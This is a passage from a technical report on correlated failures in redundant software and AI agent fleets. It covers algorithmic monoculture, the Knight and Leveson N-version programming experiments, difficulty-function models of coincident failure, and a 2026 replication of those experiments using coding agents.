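The security argument concerns rare disasters, but *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can also do harm on ordinary days. In the paper's model, two firms, going in random order, each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own noisy ranking or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second usually gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own ranking would give it an independent opinion on who is best.

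The proof needs two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second. The second firm to hire must also do better when the first hires less accurately, because that leaves better candidates. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though the people they hire would be worse overall.

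The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. In one example, two firms each hire one of three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0, and rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan also discuss. A firm's own first choice is worth 1.43 on average, and the algorithm's is worth 1.47. Each firm gains by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, but when both adopt it, their hires are worth 2.47 in total, compared with 2.48 if both had used their own rankings. A sufficiently accurate algorithm removes the loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a tight limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there, though it leaves open whether this holds in other models.

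Correlation changes the average here because the firms compete for the same people. The fleet formula differs because it holds each agent's failure probability fixed, which makes sense for separate tasks. If the shop's purchasing agents all used the same ranking of suppliers and rushed to the same one, the average purchase could get worse.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) study what happens to people when the systems that judge them share failures. An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can apply to another, but that does little good if every employer screens with similar software. They measure how much failures overlap by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. If two systems each fail 10% of people, the expected share failed by both is 1%. If the actual share is 5%, the ratio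 is 5.

They then trained groups of models either on exactly the same examples or on separate samples from the same source. The models that shared examples generally failed the same people more often, but error rates were nearly identical, so a company that checked only accuracy would have missed the difference. The pattern had exceptions, and counts of people whom every model fails are unstable because there are few such people.

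Sharing a base model had less consistent effects. Image classifiers trained from scratch on one collection of celebrity photographs failed together more than those built on a shared model called CLIP. Bommasani and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that CLIP's much broader training kept the classifiers from picking up quirks of the smaller collection. If so, a narrow set of shared lessons could make agents fail together more than a broad shared model does, though they did not test lesson stores.

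Reid and colleagues apply the monoculture argument to language-model agents. They observe that organisations normally run all their agents on one base model, because variety costs money and standardisation is convenient. When agents on one model share an error, their agreement looks like confirmation. In their invented example, five fraud-detection agents built on one model all miss a new scheme, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that such agents are also worse at correcting mistakes they receive from one another, which makes cascades more likely.

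Different models may still fail in the same ways, because they often share training data, design and training methods (as Reid and colleagues note). To measure how much the models' failures overlap, Reid and colleagues suggest giving all the agents the same test cases, including unfamiliar ones, and comparing their answers. They caution that comparing wording can mislead, because two agents may express the same wrong idea in different words.

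### What variety costs

Diversity usually means using some agents that are not the best available. Suppose the shop's best base model fails on 1% of tasks and the next best on 3%, and the shop divides its 1,000 agents evenly between them. Suppose also that failures have a correlation of 0.05 between agents on the same model and are independent between models. Compared with using the better model alone, the average number of failures doubles from 10 to 20, and the standard deviation stays at about 22. If the second model were as good as the first, the average would stay at 10 and the standard deviation would fall to 16.

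Diversity also makes a fleet harder to maintain. Schneier argued that a company running half its computers on Windows and half on Linux needs more expertise and money, though not twice as much. He also argued that one system secured by experts is far safer than two maintained by less expert staff. A fleet with several models needs separate tests, instructions and updates for each. If the engineers have time to test only one harness properly, adding a second may introduce more faults than it stops from spreading.

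Variety also raises the chance that something in the fleet will fail. If each of ten models independently has a 5% chance of a serious flaw in a given year, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 40%, compared with 5% for a single model. On average the same share of the fleet is flawed in both cases, because each of the ten models runs only a tenth of the agents. But if every agent can alter the shop's main database, a flaw in any one model can stop the whole business, so ten models are more dangerous than one. To benefit from variety, the shop would first have to limit what each group of agents can change.

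## Do separately written programs fail independently? The human experiments

Engineers tested design diversity on programs written by people long before anyone thought of varying the models in a fleet of agents. Chen and Avižienis set out N-version programming in 1978, and the argument for it has three steps.

1. Teams that work separately make different mistakes, so their programs contain different faults.
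2. Different faults cause failures on different inputs.
3. On almost any input, then, at most one program in three fails, and the other two outvote it.

The second step can mean that versions seldom fail together or, more strongly, that they fail independently. No experiment could contradict the weaker claim as Avižienis put it, because he wrote of a "low probability" of similar errors without saying how low. If versions fail independently, an engineer can multiply their failure probabilities, as in the earlier example of three programs that vote.

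Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the strong reading by counting how often programs failed on the same input, whether or not the faults looked alike.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

The specification describes one decision in an imaginary anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points that stand for radar echoes and checks 15 conditions on them, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It then combines the answers by rules that vary from input to input to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The problem came from an aerospace company. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove the ambiguities that an earlier experiment had exposed.

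Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a version in Pascal. They were told not to discuss the project with one another, and they sent their questions by email. Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging. Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have filtered out the faults that several programs shared.

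Between May and September 1984, all 27 versions ran on one million random inputs. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such events came every ten minutes, a million would equal about 20 years of use.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times. The programs averaged about 700 failures each, a failure probability of 0.0007 per input.

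Let version *i* fail with probability *pᵢ*. If the failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇).

The probability that exactly one fails is

*P*₁ = *P*₀ × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + … + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)],

where each fraction swaps one version's success for a failure. Two or more fail with probability *P* = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. The failure rates in the experiment make *P* about 0.000127, so independent programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. The real programs did so on 1,255.

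To check whether luck could explain the excess, Knight and Leveson calculated

*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*)),

where *n* is the number of inputs and *K* the number on which two or more versions failed. The top line is the excess over the expected count, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of that count, here about 11. If the programs failed independently, *z* would exceed 2.33 in only one such experiment in 100. It came to 100.51.

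That number measures how certain the result is, and a longer test would have raised it. The tenfold excess matters more to an engineer. According to the published counts, when one version failed, another version picked at random had about a 1.8% chance of failing on the same input. If failures were independent, the chance would have been about 0.05%. In the beta-factor model, 1.8% corresponds to a β of 0.018. That is small compared with the earlier hardware example, but it is still about 26 times the average failure probability, so shared failures dominate.

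Most of the coincident failures involved only two or three of the 27 versions. Exactly two versions failed on 551 inputs and exactly three on 343, but eight failed together on two inputs. Programs from different universities also failed together. One from Virginia and one from Irvine did so 325 times, when about two would be expected if they failed independently, so habits shared by students at the same university don't explain all the coincidences.

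### How different people made the same mistake

One of the shared faults concerns testing whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The angle is 0° if that point is at one end and 180° if it lies between the others. More than one student remembered the 0° case but forgot the 180° case. This omission made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

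Four students introduced another fault by comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but the programs treated two numbers as equal if they agreed to a limited precision, and a cosine hardly changes near 0°. The cosines of 0.5° and 1°, for example, are 0.99996 and 0.99985, so a program that rounds before comparing can treat different angles as equal. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected version, but it made two or more versions fail together on only eight inputs. The same mistake in four programs need not produce many coincident failures, because the rest of each program determines when the mistake causes a failure.

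Conversely, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, located the faults behind the failures and found that apparently different logical errors could make programs fail on the same inputs. This is worse for the argument, since the second step can fail even when the first holds. They attributed this to special cases among the inputs that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution, an idea other researchers had begun to express mathematically. They also doubted that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would help much.

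The shared faults arose because the students had misunderstood geometry or computer arithmetic, and Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for any of them. This counts against Regehr's guess that separately written programs fail in the same way when the difficulty lies in the specification, although other experiments fit it well. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes one called PODS, in which experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a protection program for a nuclear reactor. When the researchers compared the three programs, every fault they found came from an omission or ambiguity in the specification. Five of those faults occurred in only one program, because the teams had interpreted the text differently, and two occurred in two programs.

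The shop's wrong migration note probably has causes of both kinds, an incomplete rubric and an agent's narrow experience.

### The critics and the reply

The result annoyed Avižienis and several of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who criticised it for years in papers and at meetings. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point, and somewhat heatedly, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

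Avižienis dismissed the participants as "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson replied that his own group had also used students, and that paying them to work over the summer did not make them professionals. One Irvine participant, whose program shared failures with one by a Virginia student with no professional experience, had more than ten years of it, though this is only a single case. Knight and Leveson also suggested that students might make more random errors than professionals, which would have made N-version programming look better in the experiment than it would with professionals, but they had no data on this.

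A more serious complaint was that the programs had been developed carelessly, and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered service. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had an average failure rate of 0.0007, while versions in one UCLA experiment had failed on 27% of inputs. They admitted that the UCLA inputs might have been chosen for their difficulty. They also cited a study by Shimeall and Leveson, which found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults behind correlated failures. Testers may well overlook the same cases that programmers do.

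None of this rules out the possibility that a better process would have made a difference. Knight and Leveson asked for a controlled experiment that varied the process and kept the problem the same, but neither side had run one at the time.

The critics claimed that a UCLA experiment provided contrary evidence. UCLA had produced six versions of a flight-control program in six languages, and only one identical pair turned up among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. But different faults can cause failures on the same input, so a count of identical faults cannot show whether the versions fail independently, and the UCLA group had published no statistical test of independence. The specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms. Knight and Leveson thought this left the programmers so little freedom that the six designs were practically identical.

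Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected to what Knight and Leveson counted as a failure. He argued that a system gives a wrong result only if a majority of versions make similar errors, so they should not have counted cases where the versions were wrong in different ways. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has also failed if it gives no answer when one is needed. Each side is right for some systems. Swedish railways ran two different signalling programs and turned the signals red when the programs disagreed, which is safe because a train can wait. A flight-control program has no such safe option unless another computer can take over.

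Avižienis objected to the word "experiment", saying it implied a repeatable procedure. But Knight and Leveson had published their specification, and in 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus used it to repeat the study with coding agents, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

The experiment's real limitation, which Knight and Leveson acknowledged in their original paper, is that it covered only one small problem. Bishop gives a reason to think this problem was unusually hard for N-version programming. Many launch conditions are true if any one of a long list of checks succeeds. If a program wrongly evaluates one check as false, the mistake affects the result only when all the other checks are false. Those inputs are the same for every program, so even unrelated mistakes tend to surface together. Bishop's analysis suggests that this effect could raise coincident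 failures ten- to a hundredfold, enough to account for much of what Knight and Leveson saw.

### Twenty versions for NASA, and the same problem 17 years later

If masking were the whole explanation, programs written for a problem with little masking should have failed almost independently. In 1985, NASA sponsored an experiment on such a problem: working out the acceleration of an aircraft or spacecraft from eight sensors, some of which might be broken. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports on 20 versions that 60 programmers at four universities wrote.

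Failures were again dependent. Several teams had misunderstood the specification or the problem in nearly the same way, and one fault appeared in five versions. Bishop also describes two different faults in the part of the program that identified broken sensors. Both tended to cause failures when a sensor's status changed, so versions with different faults failed in bursts at the same moments.

Estimates of how much voting helped differ. Bishop's statistically unbiased estimate is that three versions with a majority vote failed on average a quarter as often as a single version. Knight and Leveson's reply, citing an earlier technical report, gives average failure rates of 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three, a thirtyfold improvement. Bishop's figure is probably the better one to plan with, because it is more cautious and came after the study's publication.

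Few of the trios performed close to the average. Depending on the operating mode, 60% to 80% of all trios masked every failure, while about a tenth cut failures by 20% or less. A company that builds a three-version system gets only one trio and cannot easily tell beforehand how well it will mask failures.

*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk) came closest to the comparison that both sides of the earlier dispute had wanted. In 2002, 34 teams of undergraduates in Hong Kong wrote programs for the NASA problem from a corrected specification, and the programs went through about 1,200 tests before acceptance. Each program then ran on 100,000 random inputs.

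Thirty of the 34 programs never failed. The other four failed 618, 2,760, 2 and 1,351 times. Only two pairs ever failed on the same inputs, one pair on 25 and the other on 32. Both pairs included the same poor program, whose programmers had typed in some intermediate results instead of calculating them in code. Cai and colleagues took the low share of coincident failures as support for N-version programming, and noted that without this program there would have been no coincident failures.

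Knight and Leveson's formula gives about 63 coincidences for independent failures at those rates. The programs produced 57, so the total gives no reason to reject independence. But the total includes two departures from independence that nearly cancel. The pair with 25 coincidences should have had about eight, and the two programs that failed 618 and 2,760 times should have failed together about 17 times but never did. With only four faulty programs, one more or one fewer could have changed the result. A collection such as the thousands of contest programs that van der Meulen and Revilla studied in 2008 is much better for estimating averages, though contest problems are usually far smaller than a navigation system.

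The Hong Kong result is encouraging about careful development, but teams still made the same mistakes. Before acceptance, 13 of the 34 programs set a display mode wrongly. Four failed to trim the sensor readings to 12 bits, a mistake 11 of the NASA teams had made 17 years earlier, in another language and on another continent. Testing caught these faults before they could cause coincident failures in use. Because the specification, the languages and the programmers changed along with the process, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the process.

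### Three versions or one good version?

Voting still reduced failures, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single version failed on average 702 times in a million inputs. Averaged over every possible trio, two or more members failed together about 37 times in a million, a 19-fold improvement. Multiplying the failure rates as if they were independent would have predicted about one failure in a million, an improvement of more than 600 times. In a later flight-control experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, Bishop reports an average improvement of about 13 times after the first round of acceptance tests.

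These comparisons set three versions against one typical version, which favors voting because it ignores the cost of the extra versions. Les Hatton's 1997 paper framed the choice as N versions or one good version. In a rough comparison based on Knight and Leveson's table of failures, eight of the 27 programs, including the six that never failed, did better on their own than the average trio. A buyer who could identify one of those eight would not have needed voting.

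The acceptance test could hardly separate the excellent programs from the ordinary ones, because a program that fails 702 times in a million has about an 87% chance of passing 200 random tests. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails no more than 37 times in a million, a tester would have to run about 81,000 random tests without a failure and know the right answer to each. One good version looks like the better choice where such testing is easy, but otherwise three versions offer some protection against faults that nobody has found.

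Bishop's arithmetic shows how much depends on the quality of the versions. Let *q* be the probability that a version has no faults at all, and suppose pessimistically that any two faulty versions in a trio defeat the vote. The trio is then safe if all three members are faultless, which has probability *q*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*q*²(1 − *q*). Together these come to

*q*²(3 − 2*q*).

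At *q* = 0.5, the trio's chance of being safe is also 0.5, so it is no safer than one version. At *q* = 0.9 it is 0.972, which cuts the risk from 10% to about 3%. At *q* = 0.99 the risk falls from 1% to about 0.03%. Below 0.5, the trio is less likely to be safe than a single version is to be faultless, though it may still fail less often because many pairs of faults do not coincide in practice. Bishop concludes that diversity helps most when a company's programs are already good, and should not be a substitute for careful work. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make up for an unreliable evaluator by adding more kinds of agent.

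Comparing versions during testing, before any goes into use, has a better record than these averages might suggest. When researchers ran early versions of the PODS programs against one another and investigated every disagreement, they found 31 of 33 faults. They also discovered that the supposedly perfect final programs shared a fault, because the acceptance test itself had been wrong. On the interceptor programs, the same method found 18 of 27 faults, as many as more laborious methods did. The share may have been lower partly because researchers there counted a fault only if a majority vote exposed it, so cases in which two wrong programs outvoted a correct one did not count.

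Knight and Leveson objected to relying on N-version programming for systems such as airliners, where regulators want a catastrophic failure no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at that level. Knight and Leveson never said that engineers should abandon the technique, though it would not have been their first choice. For a team that can accept a few failed migrations a year, a tenfold or even fourfold improvement could be well worth having, if the team measures it on its own agents instead of calculating it from their separate failure rates.

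## Why separately built versions fail on the same inputs

Shared misunderstandings explain some of the coincident failures in these experiments, but programs with unrelated faults also failed together more often than expected by chance. Both results make sense if some inputs are harder than others for nearly everyone. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, written for NASA, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled this idea mathematically and proved that programs can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their programmers never influence one another.

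Their illustration uses two coins. Each comes up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another, and someone picks the condition at random before tossing both. Each coin comes up tails half the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, the probability of two tails would be 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. Neither coin affects the other, but tails on one is a slight sign that the 60% condition holds, which makes tails on the other more likely.

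### The difficulty function

In the model, developing a program is like drawing one at random from all the programs that the same process could have produced. The difficulty function θ(*x*) is the probability that the program drawn fails on input *x*. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which a process can produce only four programs, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. If all but the last fail on some input, its difficulty is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7. A different process would produce the four programs with different probabilities, so difficulty depends on the development process as well as the input.

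Now draw two programs independently and run both on the same input *x*. Each fails with probability θ(*x*), so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². In use the input is random too, so we average over inputs, giving more weight to those that occur more often. A single program then fails with probability E[θ], and both fail with probability E[θ²]. The variance of θ is by definition E[θ²] − (E[θ])², and rearranging gives

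E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

An engineer who assumes independence multiplies the two failure probabilities and gets (E[θ])², which is too low by the variance of θ. This variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally difficult.

Suppose 90% of the online shop's migrations are routine, with a difficulty of 0.01, and 10% are awkward, with a difficulty of 0.2. A single agent fails with probability

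0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029.

Independence would make two separately built agents fail together with probability 0.029², or about 0.00084. The model gives

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.00409,

which is about five times as much. Awkward migrations are a tenth of the work but account for 69% of each agent's failures. When one agent fails, the migration is therefore probably an awkward one, and the other agent has a 14% chance of failing too, instead of 2.9%.

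Making each agent more reliable does not always make the pair much more reliable. If the shop eliminated every failure on routine migrations, each agent's failure rate would fall from 2.9% to 2%, but the joint rate would barely move, from 0.00409 to 0.004. Halving the failure rate on awkward migrations instead would lower each agent's overall rate about as much, to 1.9%, but would cut the joint rate to 0.00109.

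The model also accounts for the masking that Bishop blamed for many coincidences in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Suppose internal errors can affect a program's output only on a share *P*₀ of inputs, and on those inputs each program fails independently with probability *e*. Difficulty is then *e* on those inputs and zero on the rest. One program fails with probability *eP*₀, and two fail together with probability *e*²*P*₀. If the programs failed independently across all inputs, two would fail together with probability (*eP*₀)², so masking makes coincident failures 1/*P*₀ times as frequent. If errors can affect the output on only one input in 100, coincident failures are 100 times as frequent as they would be under independence, however rare the errors are.

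### Methods that find different things hard

Keeping teams apart does not remove the variance, because separate teams using the same process still find the same inputs hard. Engineers can also force diversity by requiring each team to use a different method, such as another language or algorithm. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to this case.

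Let methods A and B have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B. On a given input, one program from each method fails with probability θ_A(*x*)θ_B(*x*). Averaging over inputs and using the definition of covariance gives

E[θ_Aθ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If the methods are identical, the covariance equals the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

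Let method A be the one in the example above, and let method B have a difficulty of 0.03 on routine migrations and 0.02 on awkward ones. Its average failure probability is also 0.029. One agent of each kind would fail together with probability

0.9 × 0.01 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.00067.

That is about a sixth of the figure for two A agents, and less than the 0.00084 that independence would give.

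Most of this improvement, though, comes from B having no hard class of inputs. Two B agents would fail together with probability 0.00085, a nearly fivefold improvement on two A agents without any forced diversity. A company that compared only the A pair with the mixed pair would overestimate the benefit of diversity.

Averaged over inputs, a mixed pair fails together no more often than the average of the A pair and the B pair, because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative and so 2θ_Aθ_B is at most θ_A² + θ_B². But a mixed pair can fail together more often than the better of those two pairs. For example, suppose method C has a difficulty of 0.02 on routine migrations and 0.11 on awkward ones, again averaging 0.029. An A agent and a C agent would fail together with probability 0.00238, and two C agents with probability 0.00157.

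The guarantee is still useful to a company that cannot tell which method is better. If it picked one at random and used it twice, its expected joint failure rate would be the average of the rates for the two same-method pairs. Using one of each gives a rate that is never higher than that average. *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* (Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2014) reaches the related conclusion that forced diversity performs well in the worst case when developers do not know how reliable each method will be.

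Littlewood and colleagues warn that a very different method may also be so unreliable that adding it makes the pair worse. In the shop's case, a method that never failed on awkward migrations would have to fail on more than 45% of routine ones before pairing it with A became worse than using A twice. The threshold is that high because the pair needs only one agent to be right.

A majority vote among three agents needs at least two to be correct, and forced diversity can make it fail more often. Suppose 3% of tasks are difficult and fall equally into three kinds. Method A always fails on the first and second kinds, B on the second and third, and C on the first and third. Each method fails on 2% of all tasks, so a vote among three agents built by the same method also fails on 2%. With one agent from each method, two of the three are wrong on every difficult task, so the vote fails on 3%, although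 the same group would never fail if one correct agent were enough.

Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mix of methods when two versions out of three must be right. When one correct version is enough, and other things are equal, it is best to use every available method and spread the versions across them as evenly as possible. With five versions and three methods, that means a split of two, two and one.

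Real programs can have faults that never make both programs fail on the same input. In early versions of the PODS reactor programs, Bishop found pairs of faults in which one program's fault could only turn an output wrongly to 1 and the other's only wrongly to 0, so at least one program always gave the correct value. Littlewood and Miller also calculated a negative correlation from an experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs, but the same calculation on Knight and Leveson's programs gave a positive one. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case contrived. They expect real methods to have positively correlated difficulties, and in 2001 they saw no way to justify assuming otherwise. Even with a positive correlation, forced diversity may help if the correlation is weaker than between two versions from one method.

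For a fleet, a second base model is therefore worth adding mainly if it finds different tasks hard.

### When nearly every version is wrong

Difficulty in this sense depends little on how complicated a task is. Renaming a column while the site is running is simple, but if the shop's rubric never mentions keeping the site up, most agents may do it in one step. In the model, an ambiguous or incomplete specification like this counts as high difficulty for every agent.

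Suppose such renames are 2% of the shop's tasks, and 90% of agents get them wrong, whatever their base model. Two agents will then both fail on about 1.6% of all tasks (0.02 × 0.9²) from this cause alone. That is four times the total joint failure rate of the two A agents above.

When each agent is more likely than not to fail on an input, a majority vote is even more likely to fail. If each of three agents independently fails with probability 0.9, the majority fails with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972. Eckhardt and Lee show that as the number of voters grows, the vote's overall failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of all possible versions would fail, plus half the share on which exactly half would.

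If no input has a difficulty above 0.5, three or more voting versions do at least as well on average as one, but the gain may still be far smaller than it would be if the versions failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average version fails on about two in 10,000 inputs, and no input makes more than a tenth of all versions fail. Seventeen versions are needed to bring the vote's failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee invented these difficulties for illustration because they had no measurements.

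A wrong evaluator also hides how difficult tasks are. If the shop's evaluator passed every one-step rename, the difficulty estimated from its verdicts would be zero for tasks whose true difficulty is 0.9.

### Shared advice and shared tests

Both models assume that drawing one version does not change the probabilities for the next. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, call this the independent sampling assumption and doubt that real projects meet it. Programmers often have similar educations and use the same reference books, and a project manager who clarifies the specification for one team normally sends the clarification to every team.

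Such contact may correct the specification and so remove a fault from every version, but it may also lead every team to the same mistaken view of the problem. Suppose a clarification about awkward migrations makes two A agents always succeed or fail together on them. Before the clarification, each agent failed on 20% of those migrations, and both failed on 4%. If it lowers each agent's failure rate to 10%, both now fail on the same 10%. Each agent then fails half as often, but both fail together two and a half times as often. The pair benefits only if each agent's failure rate falls below 4%.

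This is why Salako and Strigini reject an all-or-nothing choice between completely isolating the teams and giving up diversity. Boeing gave up diverse application software for its 777 airliner, partly because isolating the teams would have restricted communication that catches mistakes in the requirements. Salako and Strigini think diverse teams that do communicate might, on average, produce a more reliable system than either extreme.

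Testing also links the failures of separately built versions. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, compared giving each version its own set of tests with giving both versions the same set. They assumed that testers notice every failure and fix the fault behind it without introducing new ones, so a fault survives only if no test exposes it.

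Let ξ(*x*, *T*) be the probability that a version fails on input *x* after testing with a randomly chosen test set *T*. If the versions use separate sets, both fail on *x* with probability (E[ξ])². If they share one, the probability is

E[ξ²] = (E[ξ])² + Var(ξ).

This is Eckhardt and Lee's formula again, except that the variance is now across test sets. The two versions were independent on this input before testing, and the shared tests made them more alike.

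Suppose a migration has a difficulty of 0.2, meaning that an untested agent fails on it with probability 0.2. Suppose also that half of all possible test sets expose the relevant faults in any agent that has them, and the other half miss them. After testing, each agent fails with probability 0.1. If two agents are tested on separate sets, both fail with probability 0.1², or 0.01. If they share a set, there is a one-half chance that it misses the faults, in which case both fail with probability 0.2², or 0.04. The overall probability of joint failure is then 0.02, which is twice the figure for separate testing but half the figure for no testing.

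Running both test sets on both agents would do better still, reducing the probability of joint failure to 0.01, the same as separate testing, and each agent's own failure probability to 0.05. Popov and Littlewood recommend pooling when tests are hard to write and easy to run, and separate sets when running them takes most of the effort. With forced diversity, the extra term in their formula is a covariance, which can be negative, so a shared set could in principle be better even without pooling, but they do not know how realistic that is.

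Comparing the versions with each other has a different weakness. In the worst case, two versions that fail together always give the same wrong answer, so comparison exposes a failure only when one of them is right. Comparing two A agents on every possible migration and repairing every fault found would then cut each agent's failure rate from 0.029 to 0.00409. The shop would see agents about seven times as reliable, but both would still fail together at a rate of 0.00409, as before. If versions that failed together always gave different answers, comparison would catch all of those failures.

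Popov and Littlewood also suggest treating a wrong instruction sent to every team as the reverse of a shared test, since it makes all versions fail on the inputs it concerns. They left the mathematics for later work. A bad note in a shared lesson store would have much the same effect on the agents that follow it as a wrong instruction has on the teams.

### From the average to one pair

The formulas give averages over all the pairs a process might produce, but a company has to use the pair it built. Each program in that pair fails on a fixed set of inputs, so their joint failure rate depends on how much the two sets overlap. Two programs that each fail on 2.9% of inputs might never fail together or might always do so. Eckhardt and Lee point out that a pair with no overlap may still come from a process for which all inputs are equally difficult, just as a fair coin may come up heads twice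 in a row.

Averages from past experiments also do not establish how often a new pair of programs will fail together. Popov and colleagues took Knight and Leveson's data and paired each Virginia program with each Irvine program. On average, both programs in a pair failed together 30 times as often as independence would predict, but only one sixty-fourth as often as a single program failed. If another project's programs were 100 times as reliable, the 30-fold increase would imply a joint failure rate of about one in a billion, while the 64-fold reduction would imply about one in ten million. Popov and colleagues know of no theoretical reason to prefer either rule, or to expect either to hold for another project.

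An average can also understate the value of diversity to a company that gets only one system. In a hypothetical case described by Littlewood and colleagues, adding a second version only halves the average failure probability, from 0.001 to 0.0005. But the company can then be 99% confident that its own system's failure probability is at most 0.001, rather than 0.01 with a single version. This could happen if the worse programs had extra faults that rarely made both versions fail on the same demand.

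To estimate the difficulty of even one input before deployment, a company would have to run many separately built programs on it. This is easier with agents, because many of them can run on the same task. But the company would still need test tasks that resemble its future work and a reliable way to judge the results.

A coarser method is to sort tasks into classes, measure each agent's failure rate in each class, multiply the two rates and average the products over the classes. For two A agents, this gives the correct 0.00409 if the shop separates routine migrations from awkward ones, and 0.00084 if it lumps them together. Littlewood and colleagues propose the class-based figure as an upper limit on the reliability anyone may claim for a pair, because tasks within a class usually vary in difficulty too. If half of the awkward migrations had a difficulty of 0.4 and the other half never caused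 a failure, the shop would still measure a 20% failure rate on awkward migrations and calculate 0.00409, but the true joint failure rate would be about 0.0081.

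## Do different models and coding agents fail on different inputs?

Hiring 27 programmers to write the same program is expensive, which for decades limited how much researchers could measure. Coding agents can write many versions cheaply, and in 2026 three groups of researchers used models to test again whether versions fail independently. All three found that versions fail together far more often than they would by chance, but their conclusions about redundancy range from discouraging to enthusiastic. Most of that disagreement comes from how each group combined the versions and what it counted as a gain.

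### Knight and Leveson's problem, solved by agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original interceptor specification to agents built from five harnesses and 23 models. Each agent wrote the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal, for a total of 69 attempts. The agents received 15 worked examples, as the students had, and no hint about which algorithms to use.

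As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests, and 48 did. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 never produced the required program, five programs crashed immediately, and four gave wrong answers. The 48 then ran on the same million random inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, 20 failed fewer than 1,000 times each, and one failed 10,469 times.

Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. This ratio is lower than the tenfold one for the students' programs, but it counts an input on which two versions failed the same as one on which 20 failed. Most of the students' coincident failures involved two or three programs, while large groups of the agents' programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Of the 210 pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 121 had identical lists of failures.

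The published totals are exactly what would result if 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs and two others both failed on ten different inputs. In that case, when one version failed, another picked at random had about a 15% chance of failing on the same input. For the students' programs, the chance was 1.8%.

Changing the language or the harness did little to prevent identical failures. Among pairs written in different languages, 81 of 146 had identical failures. So did 55% of pairs from different harnesses and 65% of pairs from the same harness. Since most harnesses ran only their own vendor's models, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

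Most of the faulty versions contained the same geometrical mistake. Their failures clustered in two of the 15 launch conditions, both of which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three points, when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. The two can differ greatly if the points are nearly in a line. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circumcircle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 contains them all. A program with this fault would wrongly report that they do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

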